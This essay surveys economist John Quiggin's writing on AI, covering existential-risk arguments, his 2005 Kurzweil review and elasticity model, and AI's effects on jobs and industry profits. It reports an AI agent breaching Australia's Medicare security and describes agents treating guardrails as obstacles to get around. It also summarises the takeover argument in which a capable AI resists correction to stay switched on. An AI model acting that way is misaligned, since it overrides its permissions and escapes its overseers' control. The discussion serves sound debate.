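# John Quiggin's skepticism about existential risk from advanced AI

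## What has John Quiggin said about AI as a threat to humanity?

John Quiggin is an Australian economist who has written about artificial intelligence since 2005, mostly on blogs. In *Ravens and robots* (John Q, 2026), a March 2026 post on the group blog Crooked Timber, he described his main theoretical field as decision theory, the study of how to choose when the consequences are uncertain. He also said he was close to formal retirement from his academic job. He has his own blog and a Substack newsletter, and he writes opinion columns for The Guardian.

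Quiggin doubts many predictions about AI, but he has said surprisingly little about whether it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

### The argument for existential risk

People who fear that AI threatens humanity differ over details, but their usual argument has four steps. The Deep Dish, a blog whose author once accepted the argument and now doubts it, summarizes the first two.

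1. Developers build an AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI. On The Deep Dish's version this is plausibly months or years away.
2. AI research is intellectual work too, so the system can do the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. This loop is recursive self-improvement. Nothing marks the human brain as the upper limit, so the loop could lead to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.
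3. The system's goals differ from ours. Developers don't write a modern AI's aims line by line. Training shapes them, and the result may not be what anyone intended. No malice is necessary: the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an interview that Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, recounts, compares humanity to an ant heap on the site of a future skyscraper. The builders have nothing against ants.
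4. Humans lose control. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and commands more resources, so a capable system has a reason to resist correction. One far more capable than its overseers may succeed.

The argument that AI threatens humanity depends on AI having different goals from ours, since a superintelligence that shared our goals would be no threat, however fast it arrived. Recursive self-improvement isn't essential to the argument, because a very large number of human-level systems with their own aims might also be hard to control.

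### Four different things to doubt

"AI skeptic" is a loose label, and it covers doubts about at least four claims.

In 2005, Quiggin questioned the claim that AI will improve at an accelerating pace until it reaches a singularity, a supposed point at which technical change becomes so fast that it transforms human life almost at once. He did so in a review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and he reposted the review in October and November 2026.

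Another is economic transformation, the claim that AI will remake work and repay the enormous sums firms are investing in it. Quiggin's posts on large language models (LLMs) relate to this claim, as does a column from November. LLMs are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In the column, *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?* (Quiggin, 2026), he finds plenty of excitement but very little productivity growth four years after ChatGPT's launch.

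The claim that AI could kill everyone is separate from the claim that the far future carries overriding moral weight. The second claim belongs to the stronger forms of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Quiggin discusses it in his posts on utilitarianism.

A formula helps to keep these apart. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, writes risk as

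R = H × E × V

where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of whatever stands exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. For AI, E is at most the value of every human life from the catastrophe until the sun burns out. Longtermists and their critics are arguing about E. Doubts about runaway capability lower H. Doubts about profits touch none of the three directly, because a technology can ruin its investors and still be dangerous. To argue that humanity would come through even if a hostile superintelligence existed, a skeptic would have to work on V.

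### What Quiggin has said directly

A non-exhaustive search of Crooked Timber and Quiggin's own blog and newsletter found no post or comment in which he argues that superintelligent AI could not cause human extinction, argues against AI safety advocates or "doomers", or says that their warnings are hype that serves the industry.

The closest Quiggin comes to addressing AI as a threat to humanity is a Guardian column of 2 October 2026, *We don’t need to panic about AI* (Quiggin, 2026), which he reposted on his newsletter the next day. He wrote it after an "AI agent", a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, breached security at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Quiggin compared the breach with recent telephone outages that left many Australians unable to reach the emergency number. People blamed those outages on the companies that ran the computers, not on the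 computers themselves, and he wants responsibility for agents' actions assigned the same way. He argues that if someone types "find Australian medicine statistics" and the result is a break-in, either that person or the corporation behind the program made a mistake and should pay. If nobody can work out which, each should be liable for the full loss, and the two can divide the cost between them.

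Quiggin then argues that agents are hard to fix. A determined engineer could usually trace a fault in an ordinary program to its source. An investigator may be able to reconstruct what an agent did, but can't learn why by inspecting its hundreds of billions of parameters (the numerical settings that training produces). Quiggin calls the idea of constraining an agent with guardrails "naive in the extreme", because it is meant to get around obstacles and will treat an external constraint as another one. He thinks the only solution in most cases is to give up abilities such as logging in with passwords or making payments. Liability would push firms to do this, and would probably slow the rush to build more powerful agents.

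Search, summaries, translation and help with coding would remain. Quiggin writes that there is no reason to fear these uses will "accidentally cause a nuclear holocaust or even drain our bank accounts".

That line is a narrow reassurance about the tools left over once the law has made autonomous agents too expensive to sell, though out of context it looks like a dismissal of existential risk. Quiggin doesn't say what would happen if firms kept building the agents. His reasons for distrusting them are close to the ones safety advocates give. A system that treats constraints as obstacles, for reasons nobody can inspect, is roughly what the fourth step of the standard argument describes, at the scale of a health database. Coding, which he lists as benign, is an obvious way AI could speed up AI research, so anyone who accepts the second step will find his list less reassuring than he does.

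His remedy has a similar limit. Liability works on something like the Medicare breach because the victims are around to claim and the firm can pay. If a disaster would cost more than a firm owns, liability deters the firm no more than the prospect of bankruptcy does, and extinction would leave no one to make a claim. Another Australian economist, the politician Andrew Leigh, by contrast, began with extinction risk in a speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May. He asked economists to give it more attention and used advanced AI as his first case study. He said markets and governments are likely to underinvest in reducing such risks because much of the benefit goes to later generations and protecting one country protects all of them.

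A decent reply on Quiggin's behalf, though he doesn't make it, is that if small harms come first and courts punish them quickly, firms may remove autonomy from their agents long before any agent could cause a large harm. That would depend on the small harms arriving in time and on liability covering systems that a company runs in its own laboratory and never sells.

Early replies on the newsletter focused on the breach. One reader said security staff would much rather blame magic AI than their own simple errors, and Quiggin liked and answered the comment. Another thought Medicare shared the blame if it had left the information publicly accessible.

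Quiggin has also written about whether superintelligence will arrive, and he is less certain than his headlines suggest. In October 2026, he gave *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) a subtitle saying that superhuman AI is, like fusion power, 20 years away, a reference to the old joke that fusion has been 20 years away for decades. Six weeks later, he made a more careful statement in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). If super-intelligent agents become a reality, he wrote, AI will grow so fast that it takes over the economy. Otherwise, it will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, leave others largely alone, and lose investors most of their money. The outcome depends largely on the elasticity of demand for computation, which is the percentage rise in the quantity of computing bought when its price falls by one per cent. He found the second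 scenario "a bit more plausible" and added that no one can tell for sure.

By "take over the economy" Quiggin seems to mean AI's share of output, not a seizure of power. Still, "a bit more plausible" leaves a substantial probability of superintelligence. A decision theorist would normally multiply that probability by how bad the outcome could be, but Quiggin's new introduction keeps its focus on investors.

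Quiggin had allowed for the same possibility about a year earlier. In *Adventures with Deep Research*, from late 2025, he described AI as roughly what Google should have become, but said he was alert to the possibility that more investment would produce something that really deserved to be called AI. He also thought that many worries about AI were either overstated or could be addressed with existing legal and conceptual tools. The worries he listed included deepfakes and power use, but not extinction. A reader commenting on his May 2025 post, *Not so deep thoughts about Deep AI*, warned that a machine intelligence without feeling or empathy would be dangerous in proportion to its autonomy. Quiggin did not reply there.

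Other skeptics have addressed the question directly, and Quiggin has not committed himself to anything as definite as their claims. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Steven Pinker (2026) approaches AI doom by examining the nature of intelligence and rationality, and distinguishes it from ordinary AI safety. Newport states flatly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI.

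### Does talk of doom serve the industry?

Other skeptics don't address the four steps, but argue that warnings of extinction help AI firms sell their products and gain power. Quiggin comes close to this argument once, in the Medicare column, where he writes that AI corporations are more comfortable talking about "rogue agents" than about their own responsibility. But his point is about excuses after an accident, and he doesn't make the broader argument.

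Philip Ball makes the point most bluntly in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, where he calls AI doom "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". The case is strongest when its several parts are taken together.

Fear of AI works as advertising because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. *Russell's Teapot*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, includes fears of human extinction among the unfalsifiable predictions that AI chief executives use to keep investors enthralled.

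In *Who Owns the Machines?*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) accuses a handful of companies of also using fear of AI to lock everyone else out of the technology. In other industries, expensive licences protect rich firms from competition in the same way. Duncan worries more about cheap AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure than about a rogue superintelligence.

Fear of AI also changes which political questions people ask. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, argued in Noema magazine that the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are the people building it. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his reasoning that once the public accepts AGI as inevitable, it stops asking whether anyone should build it, and a small group of technologists decides the future. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding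 Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, had similarly argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

All of this can happen without anyone lying. Gary Marcus thinks, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, that many people who loudly claimed AGI was near sincerely wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead.

Readers may associate the argument with Quiggin because a related one appeared on Crooked Timber, in a guest post by the researcher Shazeda Ahmed (2023). *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* came out two weeks after the British government's AI Safety Summit. Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton had been tracing the money and institutions behind AI safety since spring 2022. They found a close network that recruits through online forums and career advice, and that pays for forecasting, technical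 research and prize competitions with pools of up to $1 million. Much of it grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Ahmed worries that this network's ideas will crowd out others, so that well-documented problems such as discriminatory hiring software come to seem less urgent, while AI firms go on regulating themselves. Her claim is about attention and influence, and it could be true whether or not AI threatens humanity.

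Thirty comments followed, and Quiggin wrote none of the first 25. The most persistent critic, who signs as Alex SL, asked how an AI would kill everyone and why nobody could simply unplug the server. A year earlier, Alex SL had called fear of hostile AI magical thinking in the comments on Schliesser's (2022) *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, a post about a longtermist book. He also thought the familiar story of an AI that follows an instruction to make paperclips until nothing else is left was contradictory, because the machine has to be clever enough to defeat humanity but too stupid to understand the instruction. Another reader, MisterMr, argued that an AI has no drives, so it will never want to conquer anything.

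These arguments are about extinction itself, but the paperclip objection works only against versions in which the AI misunderstands what people meant. A system could understand that and still pursue whatever its training had instilled. It wouldn't need a drive to conquer either, since on the standard argument nearly any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on. The objection that people could switch the AI off is better for now, but it is hard to reconcile with Quiggin's view, three years later, that an agent will treat constraints as things to get around.

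Alex SL disagreed with the hype argument about motive, though. He doubted that the field's members were deliberately distracting anyone, writing that "they actually believe in X risk and alignment", and his view carries some weight because he had called the whole field baseless.

The history supports him. In 1951 Alan Turing warned that "if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do", and that even if people could turn off the power at strategic moments, the species should feel greatly humbled. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, pairs that passage with the "ultraintelligent machine" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Neither Turing nor Good had an AI company to take public. Benthall, who noticed in September 2026 that the warnings had returned just as AI firms were approaching their stock market listings, grants that such worries are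 much older and helped motivate many of the laboratories' founders. So the industry did not invent the fear, but it may amplify it, and the timing Benthall noticed is a fair reason to ask whether it does.

Duncan heads one section "A reference check is not an ad hominem", and he is right about testimony. If an executive calls an unreleased model terrifying and nobody outside the company can examine it, the executive's shareholding is a good reason to discount the report. Discounting it removes a reason to believe the claim without giving a reason to believe the opposite. The four-step argument isn't testimony, and anyone can check whether its conclusion follows, whoever repeats it.

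AI firms' interest in such warnings is also mixed, because a firm whose own staff say its product could kill people gives an argument to anyone who wants the product restricted. When several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions within a few years, Newport describes a flood of media attention and anxious discussion. Some of that attention may have impressed investors, but some may have frightened voters and regulators. The hype argument holds only if the first effect outweighs the second.

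## Why did he doubt that computing power would bring a runaway transformation?

In 2005, Quiggin wrote two essays about Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil argued that computers would match the human mind within a few decades and then far surpass it. He also expected revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to transform medicine and the economy, and eventually to make people immortal. Quiggin published the first essay, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, on Crooked Timber in September, and reused its title in 2026. *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), published eight days after the first essay, repeats most of it and adds a summary of the book and a fuller verdict.

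### Fast computers, slow everything else

Quiggin wrote that people who live among computers feel that technology is advancing rapidly, but that progress outside that narrow sector had slowed greatly. Anyone with an internet connection could download many books in minutes, but his copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from its American publisher, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a delivery by steamship. The average American also spent more time travelling by car to work and the shops than a generation earlier.

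He thought no recent product of biotechnology compared with penicillin or the contraceptive pill. A reader, Erich Schwarz, replied that tests from molecular biology had kept HIV from spreading through the blood supply. Quiggin conceded in the second essay that someone could make that case, but thought old-fashioned public health had probably done more. He also thought two decades of talk about using nanotechnology to build things atom by atom had produced almost nothing.

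An anonymous commenter objected that Kurzweil had made claims about a few carefully chosen fields and had never promised an end to traffic jams. The objection is fair, because one fast-moving field could transform everything if it were the right one. But its effects would first have to spread into the slow parts of the economy, and Quiggin's more interesting argument is about whether they would.

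### The knife-edge

Quiggin took only one part of Kurzweil's case seriously, Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. Doubling every two years means a thousandfold increase over twenty years, and Quiggin asked what people would do with the extra computing power.

People might use computers for mostly the same things as before, only faster and at almost no cost. Computing would then add less and less to growth, and the rest of the economy, where productivity growth had been slowing for decades, would nearly stop growing. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, as it had already done with photography and music, and each would then improve as fast as computing.

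Quiggin expressed the choice through the elasticity of demand for computation, *e*. When the price falls by one per cent, people buy *e* per cent more, so over large changes the quantity varies as the price *p* to the power −*e*. Spending is price times quantity:

spending ∝ p × p^(−e) = p^(1 − e)

After a thousandfold fall in price, small differences in *e* have large effects.

| Elasticity | Computing bought | Spending on computing |
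|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 250 times as much | falls to a quarter |
| 1.0 | 1,000 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.2 | about 4,000 times as much | rises about fourfold |

Spending matters because a sector's contribution to overall growth is roughly its share of the economy times its productivity growth. Quiggin put productivity growth in a digitized sector at 70 per cent a year. If such sectors make up 5 per cent of the economy, they add 3.5 percentage points to growth. At 30 per cent they add 21 points, and an economy growing at that rate doubles in under four years. Only an elasticity very close to one would keep growth at its usual rate of about 3 per cent. Economists call this a knife-edge result because stability depends on a single value.

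Quiggin's figure of 70 per cent a year is somewhat high. He took it from modem speeds, but a rise from 2,400 bits a second to one million in fifteen years is about 50 per cent a year, and doubling every two years is only 41 per cent. At 41 per cent, the two contributions fall to about 2 and 12 percentage points, though the second would still be extraordinary.

Even an economy on the runaway path could look fairly normal for a long time. Quiggin guessed that the elasticity was "a bit greater than one, but not a lot". If it were 1.1, a thousandfold fall in price over twenty years would only double spending on computing, taking the sector from 5 to 10 per cent of the economy.

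Quiggin suspected there might be a good reason for the elasticity to be near one. In weather forecasting, each equal step of improvement requires multiplying the amount of computing. He admitted that he still needed to work through the idea, but his conclusion does follow if a quantity *q* of computing is worth *a* × log *q*, so that every doubling adds the same value. Buyers purchase computing until the value of one more unit, *a*/*q*, equals its price *p*. Then *p* × *q* = *a*, so they spend the same total whatever the price, and the elasticity is exactly one. If most uses of computing are like weather forecasting, steady growth doesn't depend on a coincidence.

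In the second essay, he mistakenly described such problems as "polynomial in complexity" when he meant exponential. A polynomial problem of size *n* might take *n*² steps, and an exponential one 2ⁿ. If computing power doubles every two years, the size of the largest solvable *n*² problem also grows exponentially, but the size of the largest solvable 2ⁿ problem grows by one unit per doubling. Only the exponential case fits his argument. A reader noticed the mistake within half an hour. In *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, the copy on his own blog, Quiggin (2005) told another reader who had spotted it that he must have been "half-asleep".

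### What he concluded

Quiggin was "unconvinced that the Singularity is near" and thought it was still best considered science fiction. But he added that, unlike most of Kurzweil's critics, he wouldn't rule out information technology spreading through large sectors of the economy and producing faster growth than any in history. He wrote that even a small probability of this would make a big difference to the expected returns on investments and would be worth planning for.

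Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the economy grows at 3 per cent a year and a 5 per cent chance that it grows at 70 per cent. In the likely case, the economy is 16 per cent larger after five years. The average over both cases is 81 per cent larger, and nearly all of the difference comes from the unlikely case. The same arithmetic applies to unlikely disasters, though Quiggin used it only for growth.

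Seven years later, John Q (2012), in *Singularity review repost*, reposted the review, commenting "I don't see the need to change much". This version had the correct term for exponential problems and a new paragraph on the economist William Baumol's point that a haircut takes as long as it did a century ago, so services absorb a growing share of workers. In 2005, a reader had suggested including Baumol.

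The essays wrongly say that chip speed was doubling every two years. A reader of Quiggin's blog pointed out in 2005 that chips had stopped getting much faster because they overheated, and Quiggin said he would check. The claim was still there in 2012, when John Mashey objected that Intel had reached about 3 gigahertz in 2002 and that steady doubling would have meant nearly 100 gigahertz by 2012. Manufacturers were instead putting more processors on each chip, which helps only when a program can split its work into parts that run at the same time. Mashey gave graphics as an example of work that splits well. AI work turned out to split well too, and it came to run largely on graphics chips.

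### Arguing over the elasticity

Tyler Emerson was Kurzweil's most persistent defender in the 2005 threads. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists him as the organization's executive director at the time, when it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Emerson objected to Quiggin's remark that no exponential trend can continue indefinitely. He wrote that computing power per dollar had grown exponentially for a century, through five technologies from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits. He argued that the limits were too distant to matter, because the physicist Seth Lloyd had calculated that one kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ calculations a second.

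A commenter called abb1 replied that a trend which must stop eventually could stop at any time, though he found the argument from physics much better than the argument from history. Quiggin dropped the disputed sentence from the version he reposted in 2012, and added that Kurzweil accepts there are limits but doesn't think they constrain progress. None of this weakens the knife-edge model, which already assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper.

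Another commenter, Lemuel pitkin, challenged the elasticity by asking how many desk lamps you would have in your office if electricity were free. Quiggin answered that the relevant question was how many things we would electrify that we currently don't. The price of computation had already fallen by a factor of about a million in thirty years, and the amount people used had risen by an even larger factor.

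They also disagreed about how errors in official statistics affect the measured elasticity. When a new computer is better than last year's at the same price, statisticians record a fall in price. Pitkin thought that exaggerating the improvement would push the measured elasticity towards one, while Quiggin said it would push it down. The exaggeration adds the same amount to the measured fall in price and the measured rise in quantity, which pulls their ratio towards one from either side. If the true elasticity was above one, as Quiggin believed, this would lower the measured figure, so both were right. Quiggin avoided the problem by looking at the share of total spending that goes to products driven by information technology, where the two exaggerations cancel.

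Pitkin's best objection was that people were buying more computing partly because it was cheaper, but also because their tastes had changed as they discovered computer games. If price explains less of the increase, the true elasticity is lower and the free-good scenario becomes more likely. Quiggin replied that with prices falling at 70 per cent a year and incomes rising at 3 per cent, it was safe enough to concentrate on price. This reply covers rising incomes but doesn't address changing tastes. He agreed, though, that computers would keep spreading even if technical progress stopped, since people hadn't caught up with what the existing ones could do.

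In the 2012 thread, JW Mason revealed that he had been lemuel pitkin, and he applied something close to Quiggin's own test. Between 2001 and 2011, the value of all the computers in the United States rose 3 per cent, while the value of all business equipment and software rose 39 per cent. "Jury's in: no singularity for us," he wrote. His figures leave out businesses that computers made possible, so they don't quite settle the matter, but they seem to fit computing becoming a free good better than they fit a takeover. Quiggin commented four times in that thread, about his overdue book, farming and transport, but didn't reply to Mason.

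### AI that improves AI

In the sixth comment on the first essay, Brett Bellmore raised a problem that the elasticity can't account for. He wrote that human engineers limit the speed of technical progress, so the curve would spike only once AI tools could improve themselves. Such recursive self-improvement is the second step of the standard argument for existential risk.

Quiggin's model has no place for it. Moore's Law sets the speed at which computing gets cheaper, and nothing that people do with the computers changes that speed. Write *A* for the power of the technology and *g* for its growth rate:

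dA/dt = g × A

With a constant *g*, this is ordinary exponential growth, and as P.M. Lawrence pointed out under the second essay, exponential growth never reaches a singularity. If better technology also speeds up research, *g* depends on *A*. A simple version is

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + φ)

where *c* is a constant and φ measures whether better tools speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. If φ is zero, growth is exponential again. If it's negative, growth slows. With any positive φ, however small, *A* becomes infinite at a finite date, though in reality some physical limit would intervene first. So self-improvement has a knife-edge of its own, and demand for computation doesn't determine which side we are on.

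Quiggin had reasons to leave this out. He was reviewing a book whose argument relied on Moore's Law, and no AI at the time could do research. A reader of his blog noted that the fastest computers had become roughly 540 times more powerful in 25 years without any breakthrough in AI. But people were already discussing another kind of singularity. On his website, Yudkowsky says the kind he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", and traces it to I. J. Good's idea of a machine clever enough to rewrite itself.

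Readers repeatedly raised this gap. One commenter on Quiggin's blog called the elasticity an effect rather than a cause, arguing that if computers can take over practically everything, they will, and economists will then measure a high elasticity. I think this is the most damaging comment in any of the threads, because it means that nobody can use the model to make a forecast without first answering the question about AI. The anonymous defender of Kurzweil told Quiggin that refuting the singularity required showing that machine intelligence couldn't keep rising. Quiggin replied to that commenter's points about life expectancy but not to this one, and he never answered Bellmore.

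A reader, Alex SL, made the best case against a rapid loop in 2012, arguing that even a brilliant machine must run experiments and build prototypes, which can't be hurried. Kiwanda answered that intelligence also helps in choosing which experiments to run, and that chimpanzees wouldn't contribute much to biology even with more time. They were disagreeing about the size of φ in the equation.

### The model in 2025 and 2026

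Quiggin's test now gives a different result from the one Mason found. In *Contributions to percent change in real private fixed investment*, from the St. Louis Federal Reserve's economic database (FRED), computing equipment and software added 0.44 percentage points to investment growth at the end of 2024, then 7.55 points in the first quarter of 2025 and 4.51 in the second. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, while business investment as a whole grew at 12.7 per cent. Those rates are adjusted for price changes, so computing equipment took a rising share of investment spending unless its price was falling at least about 18 per cent a year relative to everything else firms invest in.

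The quantity of computing has grown even faster. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the price of computing had fallen at the old pace of Moore's Law, that would imply an elasticity of about 2.6, well within the runaway range. But Pitkin's objection applies fully here. Firms are buying chips because AI can do new things and they expect it to do more, not just because chips are cheaper.

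Overall growth has been good but not unusual. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts the average since 1947 at 3.1 per cent and notes that much of the AI spending went on imports, so it added less to American output than it seems to. Growth was only 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

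Quiggin's second scenario requires computing to make a growing part of the economy more productive, year after year. A boom in building data centers is a different kind of growth, because data centers count towards output when firms build them, even if nobody later finds a profitable use for them. So far, the national accounts show the rising share of investment but not the explosive growth.

Two reports add evidence for Bellmore's mechanism. The evaluator METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, tracks the length of tasks that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, mostly in software, and METR finds that the length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold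 a year. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

That isn't yet a runaway loop. Commenters in 2005 had already brought up Amdahl's Law, the rule that when you speed up only part of a job, the rest soon limits the overall speed. If a laboratory's work consisted entirely of such tasks and agents did 46 per cent of it instantly, research would still go less than twice as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, so the last stretch of automation speeds up research far more than the first. OpenAI's agents also performed unevenly, succeeding at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to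 serve models to users.

People who follow this evidence closely disagree about how soon the remaining tasks will be automated. The researcher Ege Erdil, among those who expect a longer wait, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026). But he also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In 2005, Quiggin thought a much smaller chance of a much milder transformation was worth planning for.

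## What does he expect from language models and the AI industry?

In 2025, Quiggin recalled that after first trying ChatGPT in 2022, he had predicted it would wipe out large categories of "bullshit jobs" without causing mass unemployment. He seems to have meant *AI is coming for bullsh\*t jobs* (John Q, 2022), which he published on 8 October 2022, several weeks before ChatGPT came out. The post is about Jasper, a program for writing advertising copy and blog posts, and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

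### Jobs

Quiggin expected the AI writing tool Jasper to speed up the kind of work the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", which even the people doing it think is pointless. He thought it would cut the time needed to turn a press release into a news story from an hour or so to a few minutes, and do the same for the memos in which managers justify corporate decisions. He had it write a puff piece about the University of Queensland, and reckoned he could produce one for every Australian university in a morning. The piece ranked Queensland 28th in the world, but a reader looked it up and found it was 54th. When Quiggin asked for his own CV, Jasper made up a new wife, a book, and visiting professorships at Harvard and MIT.

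The post was milder than Quiggin remembered. He expected writers who were good at prompting to do routine work much faster, and he didn't say how many jobs would be lost. Some readers thought this still went too far. Ebenezer Scrooge replied that memos are a small part of a manager's job, which is mostly getting people to work together. MisterMr argued that once anyone can produce a brochure for free, brochures will no longer impress anyone, so institutions will find a new way to compete for attention and hire people to do it.

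By April 2025 Quiggin thought his prediction had probably been an overestimate. In November 2026, he looked at job cuts at four Australian companies and found little sign of an AI job apocalypse. National Australia Bank has announced a mass sacking in most years since 2010, but the size of its workforce hasn't changed. Qantas is moving 850 jobs to India, and he asked why it would bother if AI were about to do them. He was more worried about Canva, which sells simple design software by subscription, because anyone can now get a passable poster from an AI in seconds. His forecast that there would be no mass unemployment has held so far. It's too early to say whether whole categories of office work will disappear.

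### From summaries to mathematics

In *Not so deep thoughts about Deep AI*, posted on Crooked Timber on 30 April 2025, Quiggin described trying OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report with references. He asked it whether Canada should adopt the euro, and thought the answer was as good as he would expect from a competent research assistant or a standard consultant's report. An assistant would have needed a couple of days. He expected research to become more productive, but not radically different, because coding and research had been getting steadily more automated for decades.

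That September, in *Is Deep Research deep?* (John Q, 2025), he described using Deep Research for a book arguing that we shouldn't worry about low birth rates. For example, he would ask whether the theorists who explained falling birth rates had expected populations to stabilize. He immediately looked up every reference to make sure it existed, and read the abstract or a review to check the summary. Quiggin found that this saved him a lot of time, but thought the program was "still just doing summarisation". He had no answer to whether it deserved to be called AI, and said he didn't really need one.

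Six months later Quiggin used Deep Research for something harder. The philosopher Carl Hempel had noticed that "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a white shoe seems to be evidence about ravens. In *Robots and ravens*, the version of *Ravens and robots* on his own blog, Quiggin imagines a world with one raven and one shoe, whose colours are independent. Seeing the shoe then gives you no evidence about the raven's colour. Deep Research found a more complicated version of this argument from the 1960s by I. J. Good, who also wrote about the ultraintelligent machine. It also made a case for the opposite view, which led Quiggin to refine his own argument.

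He ended up thinking that nobody can judge probabilities without some model of the world. A small calculation supports him by showing that whether a white shoe is evidence about a raven's color depends on how you came to see the shoe. Suppose the raven and the shoe are each equally likely to be black or white. If you look at the shoe and it's white, the chance that the raven is black stays at one half. Now suppose someone picks a white object at random and it turns out to be the shoe. Knowing only that there was a white object to pick, you would have put the chance of a black raven at one third. Learning that the object is the shoe raises it to two thirds, because a white raven might have been picked instead.

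Quiggin turned the exchange into a paper, which he doesn't plan to submit anywhere. He concluded that journals will receive more and more AI-assisted papers that are "plausibly publishable" rather than slop. Good journals in economics and philosophy already reject over 90 per cent of submissions, and he expects acceptance to depend on luck or connections. He also noticed that the program eventually agreed with him, as LLMs usually do, so its agreement is weak evidence for his view.

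Language models' work in mathematics has since gone well beyond summarisation. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three preprints a day later, and Retraction Watch reported that they contained a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (*New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026). About 45 per cent of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (*...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026).

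Two weeks after that release, Quiggin was still thanking AI "in its role as improved Google", having just used it that way. By the end of November he included mathematics among the fields that AI might radically transform. Economics and philosophy may change more slowly, because computers can't check whether arguments in those fields, such as Quiggin's about ravens, are right.

### Copying and profits

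In April 2025, Quiggin argued that the AI boom would collapse even if AI was useful. Once OpenAI had shown that LLMs were possible, other firms could copy the idea. If their models were good enough for most purposes, competition would push prices down, and the firms that had spent tens of billions of dollars would never earn matching profits. He thought DeepSeek had proved this "reasonably conclusively", since a medium-sized Chinese company had built it for a claimed $500 million and was charging much less than OpenAI charged for ChatGPT. He expected the collapse to bring down the share prices of most of the largest American technology companies.

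Customers can also leave easily. Alex SL pointed out that a large company can't easily give up Excel, and that people can't move all their friends to another social network, but programmers can switch between AI models without much trouble. Quiggin himself pays OpenAI $20 a month and would switch to a rival if the price doubled. If every firm charged $100, he would buy a powerful computer and run a model at home.

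DeepSeek shows that leading models can be imitated cheaply, but this ruins the leaders only if the imitators stay close behind. In November 2026, Quiggin estimated that the cheap "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, were about a year behind. A reader, Thomas Gordon Hewitt, put the gap at four to eight months and said his son used them for all but the hardest programming tasks. A year's lead is worth little if AI has stopped improving. But at the pace METR measured, a model a year behind can handle software tasks only about a tenth as long, and some customers will pay a lot for the difference. The leaders would still have to keep spending to stay ahead, so even fast progress doesn't guarantee profits.

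In *AI Electricity use* (John Q, 2026), from June, Quiggin estimated the revenue needed to justify the share prices. If investors pay 30 times annual profits, a company worth $1 trillion has to earn a bit over $30 billion a year. With a 30% profit margin, that takes about $100 billion in sales. He wrote that there was "simply no way that demand can grow enough". ChatGPT already had 900 million weekly users, and most people he knew were unlikely to pay. He thought businesses had been disappointed by "tokenmaxxing", a fad in which some firms rated workers by how much AI they used.

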